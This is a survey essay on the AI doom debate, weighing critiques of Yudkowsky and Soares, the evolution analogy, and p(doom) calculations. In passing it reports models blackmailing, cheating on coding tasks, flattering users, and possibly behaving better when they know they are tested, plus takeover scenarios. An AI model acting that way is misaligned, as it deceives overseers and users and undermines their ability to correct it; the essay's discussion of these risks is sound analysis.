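The critics below were answering Yudkowsky, or Yudkowsky and Soares. Wong's own summary has no known published reply. He said only that he hadn't heard a cogent argument, which could be true even if he hadn't looked very hard for one. Many essays against the doomer case are now available, and *Against Doom and Pause AI* is an annotated reading list of them. The dispute continues. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander (2026) set out to answer the psychologist's reasons for thinking that AI might not be so dangerous. Seven weeks later, Pinker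 (2026) published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long essay on the difference between AI safety and AI doom.

### Possible, likely or nearly certain

People who say that AI could kill everyone may mean that the chance is too large to ignore, and a few percent would be enough for that. They may mean that doom is likely. Geoffrey Irving (2026), for example, puts the chance at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Or they may mean that doom is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

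A critic can refute the claim that doom is nearly certain by showing that one step of the argument might well fail. To show that doom isn't a serious possibility, the critic has to show that a step almost surely fails, which is much harder when nobody has built a superintelligence to check.

Few people try to answer the doomer argument. One commenter under *AI Might Kill Everyone* does, starting from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. That implies a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any given decade, and the commenter puts the human risk over the next ten years even lower, at about 1 in 10 million. But the average comes from species that never built anything smarter than themselves, so it is a poor guide to the risk for a species that is trying to. *AI Might Kill Everyone* itself puts the chance of doom at a few percent and accepts 30% as a sane estimate.

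Even a risk of a few percent may be enough to act on. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher complains that it is usually unclear whether colleagues who dismiss the danger think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore a risk that isn't negligible. The philosopher finds both positions unreasonable.

### Is training like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, wrote a long reply in 2023 to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky. Much of the reply concerns Yudkowsky's claim that training doesn't reliably produce the goals the trainers intended, and the comparison with evolution he uses to support that claim.

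Pope objects that evolution never trained a human brain. It shaped the genome, which sets up a learning process, partly by fixing what a person finds rewarding. What the person learns is stored mostly in the connections between neurons and is not passed on genetically. Engineers who train an AI directly adjust its weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. The weights correspond to the connections between neurons, which evolution could influence only indirectly.

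He applies this to one of Yudkowsky's favourite examples, ice cream. In Yudkowsky's version, evolution built people to want honey and strawberries, the world changed, and they turned out to want ice cream. An AI might likewise turn out to want something strange once it leaves training. Pope replies that no single brain went from the old world to the new one. A modern person grew up around ice cream, tried some, found it rewarding and learned to seek out more. The equivalent for AI would be rewarding a model for doing something bad and then finding that it does more of it. His remedy is to avoid rewarding AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because companies often use a learned reward function without knowing exactly what it rewards.

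He also points out that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have rewarded them for caring about it. An AI that learns from human writing does get a concept of human values, so its trainers can try to reward it for caring about those values.

The best reply comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, under a copy of a 2025 essay in which Barnett and colleagues make the same objection to the evolution analogy. Engineers can change every weight in a model, but that doesn't mean they know what the weights should be. They set them using a simple scoring rule and a standard update procedure, both of which would fit easily into DNA. In practice, the commenter says, engineers "define some loss functions on vibes and see what works".

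OpenAI's GPT-4o is a useful example. S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated Mechanize's essay point by point, notes that the model's training favoured flattery, although OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid it. Pope was right about the mechanism, since the model learned what its training rewarded. But OpenAI had strong reasons to follow his remedy and still failed to do so.

Another reply, *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, addresses a companion post by Pope and leaves evolution out altogether. It asks why AI couldn't start improving many times faster than before, regardless of what happened to early humans. The question is fair, because removing a bad analogy takes away only one reason to believe something. Pope seems to allow for this, since his own estimate of 5%, though far below Yudkowsky's 99.5%, is still one chance in twenty.

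### What would count against it?

Barnett and colleagues mainly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer too little evidence for their prediction that present training methods will produce minds with alien preferences. The closest thing to empirical support that the three critics found was a list in the book's online appendix of six kinds of bad behaviour by real models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and Grok's antisemitism. They reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, and that it is rare, since millions of people use AI every day and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill anyone.

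Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a company trains its chatbot to seem friendly, so a friendly manner is poor evidence about what is going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would let someone believe anything. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They call the theory unfalsifiable because it explains any outcome after the fact but never makes a clear prediction.

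The cookie comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust a coworker's cookies because they have long experience of coworkers who could have poisoned them and didn't, but they have no such experience with AIs capable of taking over the world. S.K. similarly argues that no known model could survive without people or defeat them, so a model that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Both sides therefore expect today's models to behave well.

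Commenters on the forum also rejected the demand for experiments. One argued that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, and that "logical chains and structural arguments are still valid epistemic tools". Another called alien preferences a red herring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too. This seems right, and it makes calling the bad behaviour human much less reassuring, since humans such as Hitler have done great harm.

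An engineer can say that a bridge will collapse under a load nobody has put on it, because the equations have been tested on a great many other bridges. The doomer argument has no comparable testing behind it. Its premises about how training shapes goals are claims about the world, and the logic that follows from them, however good, can't show that they are true. Without tests, it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.5% sure of them. Barnett and colleagues argue against that sort of confidence, but they don't say that the risk is close to zero.

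They also dispute the idea that there may be no second try. They see a long middle stretch between an AI that can do nothing and one that can take over the world, and they place Microsoft in it, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through the same stretch, so people will have time to notice and correct problems. OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, seeing what went wrong and patching it, without any general solution to alignment.

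S.K. answers with the story in *AI 2027*, in which a company improves its models one at a time. Its researchers can't read an intermediate model's reasoning, so they don't notice that it has gone wrong. The story isn't evidence, but it shows what the critics are assuming, since repeated correction only works on faults that somebody can see. The company also has to bother to look for them, and after watching Google launch Gemini, Mowshowitz doubted that it would.

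A good test result wouldn't settle this either. Suppose a company's model broke the rules in 30% of tests, and the company cut that to 3%. The critics could call that successful correction and expect the next version to do better. Yudkowsky could reply that 3% is terrible if some future system needs only one chance to do something irreversible. S.K. thinks the leading models probably know when somebody is testing them, so the model might have broken fewer rules partly because it knew it was being tested.

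### How to get 2.6%

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. He reached the figure by listing five ways in which people might escape, and he gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed:

| Way out | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
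| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Better alignment methods work | 70% | 30% |
| The AI has a near miss, and people shut it down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI isn't able to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

Doom requires all five to fail, so he multiplied the last column: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026, or about 2.6%. He finds even this number horrifying. It leaves out the chance that people use AI to cause doom on purpose, which he puts at about 8%. If the two risks hardly overlap, his total is a little over 10%.

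Someone much more sympathetic to Yudkowsky can also end up with a low probability of doom. A reader who gives each of his five steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at about 17% for all five. This reader has not refuted any of the steps but still expects people to survive.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, published a long rebuttal. He accuses Bentham's Bulldog of the "multiple stage fallacy", Yudkowsky's name for a set of mistakes that make almost anything look improbable. People who imagine an early stage going badly don't adjust their estimates for the later stages enough. They forget other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give each stage a middling probability, so a long enough list of stages will drive the overall probability towards zero.

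Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said he had avoided it by assuming at each stage that the earlier escapes had failed. Harms doesn't think saying so is enough, and the two 70% figures in the middle of the table show why he might be right. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 95% chance of working if it is easy and a 45% chance if it is hard. Before anyone tries them, each approach has a 70% chance of working. Multiplying the two 30% chances of failure gives a 9% chance that neither works, but the correct figure is about 15%, because both are more likely to fail if the problem is hard. Someone who has just watched ordinary training fail should therefore give the better methods about a 49% chance instead of 70%. That one correction raises the overall estimate from 2.6% to 4.4%.

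These numbers are invented, and Bentham's Bulldog could reply that he would have given the better methods more than 70% to begin with. Still, the same worry applies to the shutdown. In a world where people have already failed twice to align their AI, they may be careless or hurried, and so less likely to act on a near miss.

Multiplying probabilities can also make doom look too likely. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, because 99% feels about right for a year they know nothing about. Multiplied together, those yearly chances imply a 63% chance of doom over the century.

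Harms also objects that the table omits some dangers. One hostile AI might do enormous damage even if nearly all the others were aligned, or people might gradually lose control without any attack. He also disputes that present models are friendly, and thinks they mostly look that way because they are too weak to do much harm. Bentham's Bulldog partly conceded this when they talked, and said it was less that the models had been nice than that they hadn't been acting on their own. But part of the rebuttal may not address what Bentham's Bulldog meant, because much of Harms's section on ordinary training argues against one method, in which people rate a model's answers. Harms later added that if Bentham's Bulldog had meant ordinary alignment methods in general, much of that section might not work.

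The book is a short introduction for the general public, and Harms concedes that a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as its authors has made a mistake. He says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. If he is right, the argument that the public can read shouldn't make Wong nearly certain of doom, however few good replies he has heard.

Harms and Gold (2026, *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*) both dislike p(doom) altogether, though they object from opposite sides. Gold thinks a figure like Hubinger's 10% sounds more authoritative than it should, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. The same objection applies equally to 2.6% and 99.5%. But the calculations still show which assumptions matter most. If Bentham's Bulldog lowered his two alignment figures from 70%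 to 50% and kept everything else the same, his total would be 7.2%.

### An undecided mathematician

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes trying to make up his mind. He says he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He had put off thinking about the subject, partly because he feared what he might then feel obliged to do. When somebody gave him the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, he read it within a day and found it better than he had expected.

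Gowers sorts the debate into layers. The bottom layer is the objections people raise when they first hear about the danger, the next is the standard answers, and the one above is the replies to those answers. In January 2025, the month of Wong's summary, Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that never came out. Gowers now thinks he offered little more than bottom-layer arguments, mainly that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody.

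If a mathematician of Gowers's standing could talk to Yudkowsky for three hours without getting past the first layer, it is easier to believe that Wong hadn't heard a good objection by then either. But Gowers is describing what he had thought of at the time, and Pope's reply was already two layers up.

He has moved towards taking the danger seriously, though he says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hopes people who dismiss it for first-layer reasons will at least learn that those reasons have been answered and look for rebuttals to the answers. He compares them to climate deniers who repeat a point long after others have addressed it. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because climate scientists can usually support their second-layer answers with measurements, while much of the second layer on AI still consists of thought experiments. A newcomer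 who hears the standard answer may therefore have good reason to keep arguing.
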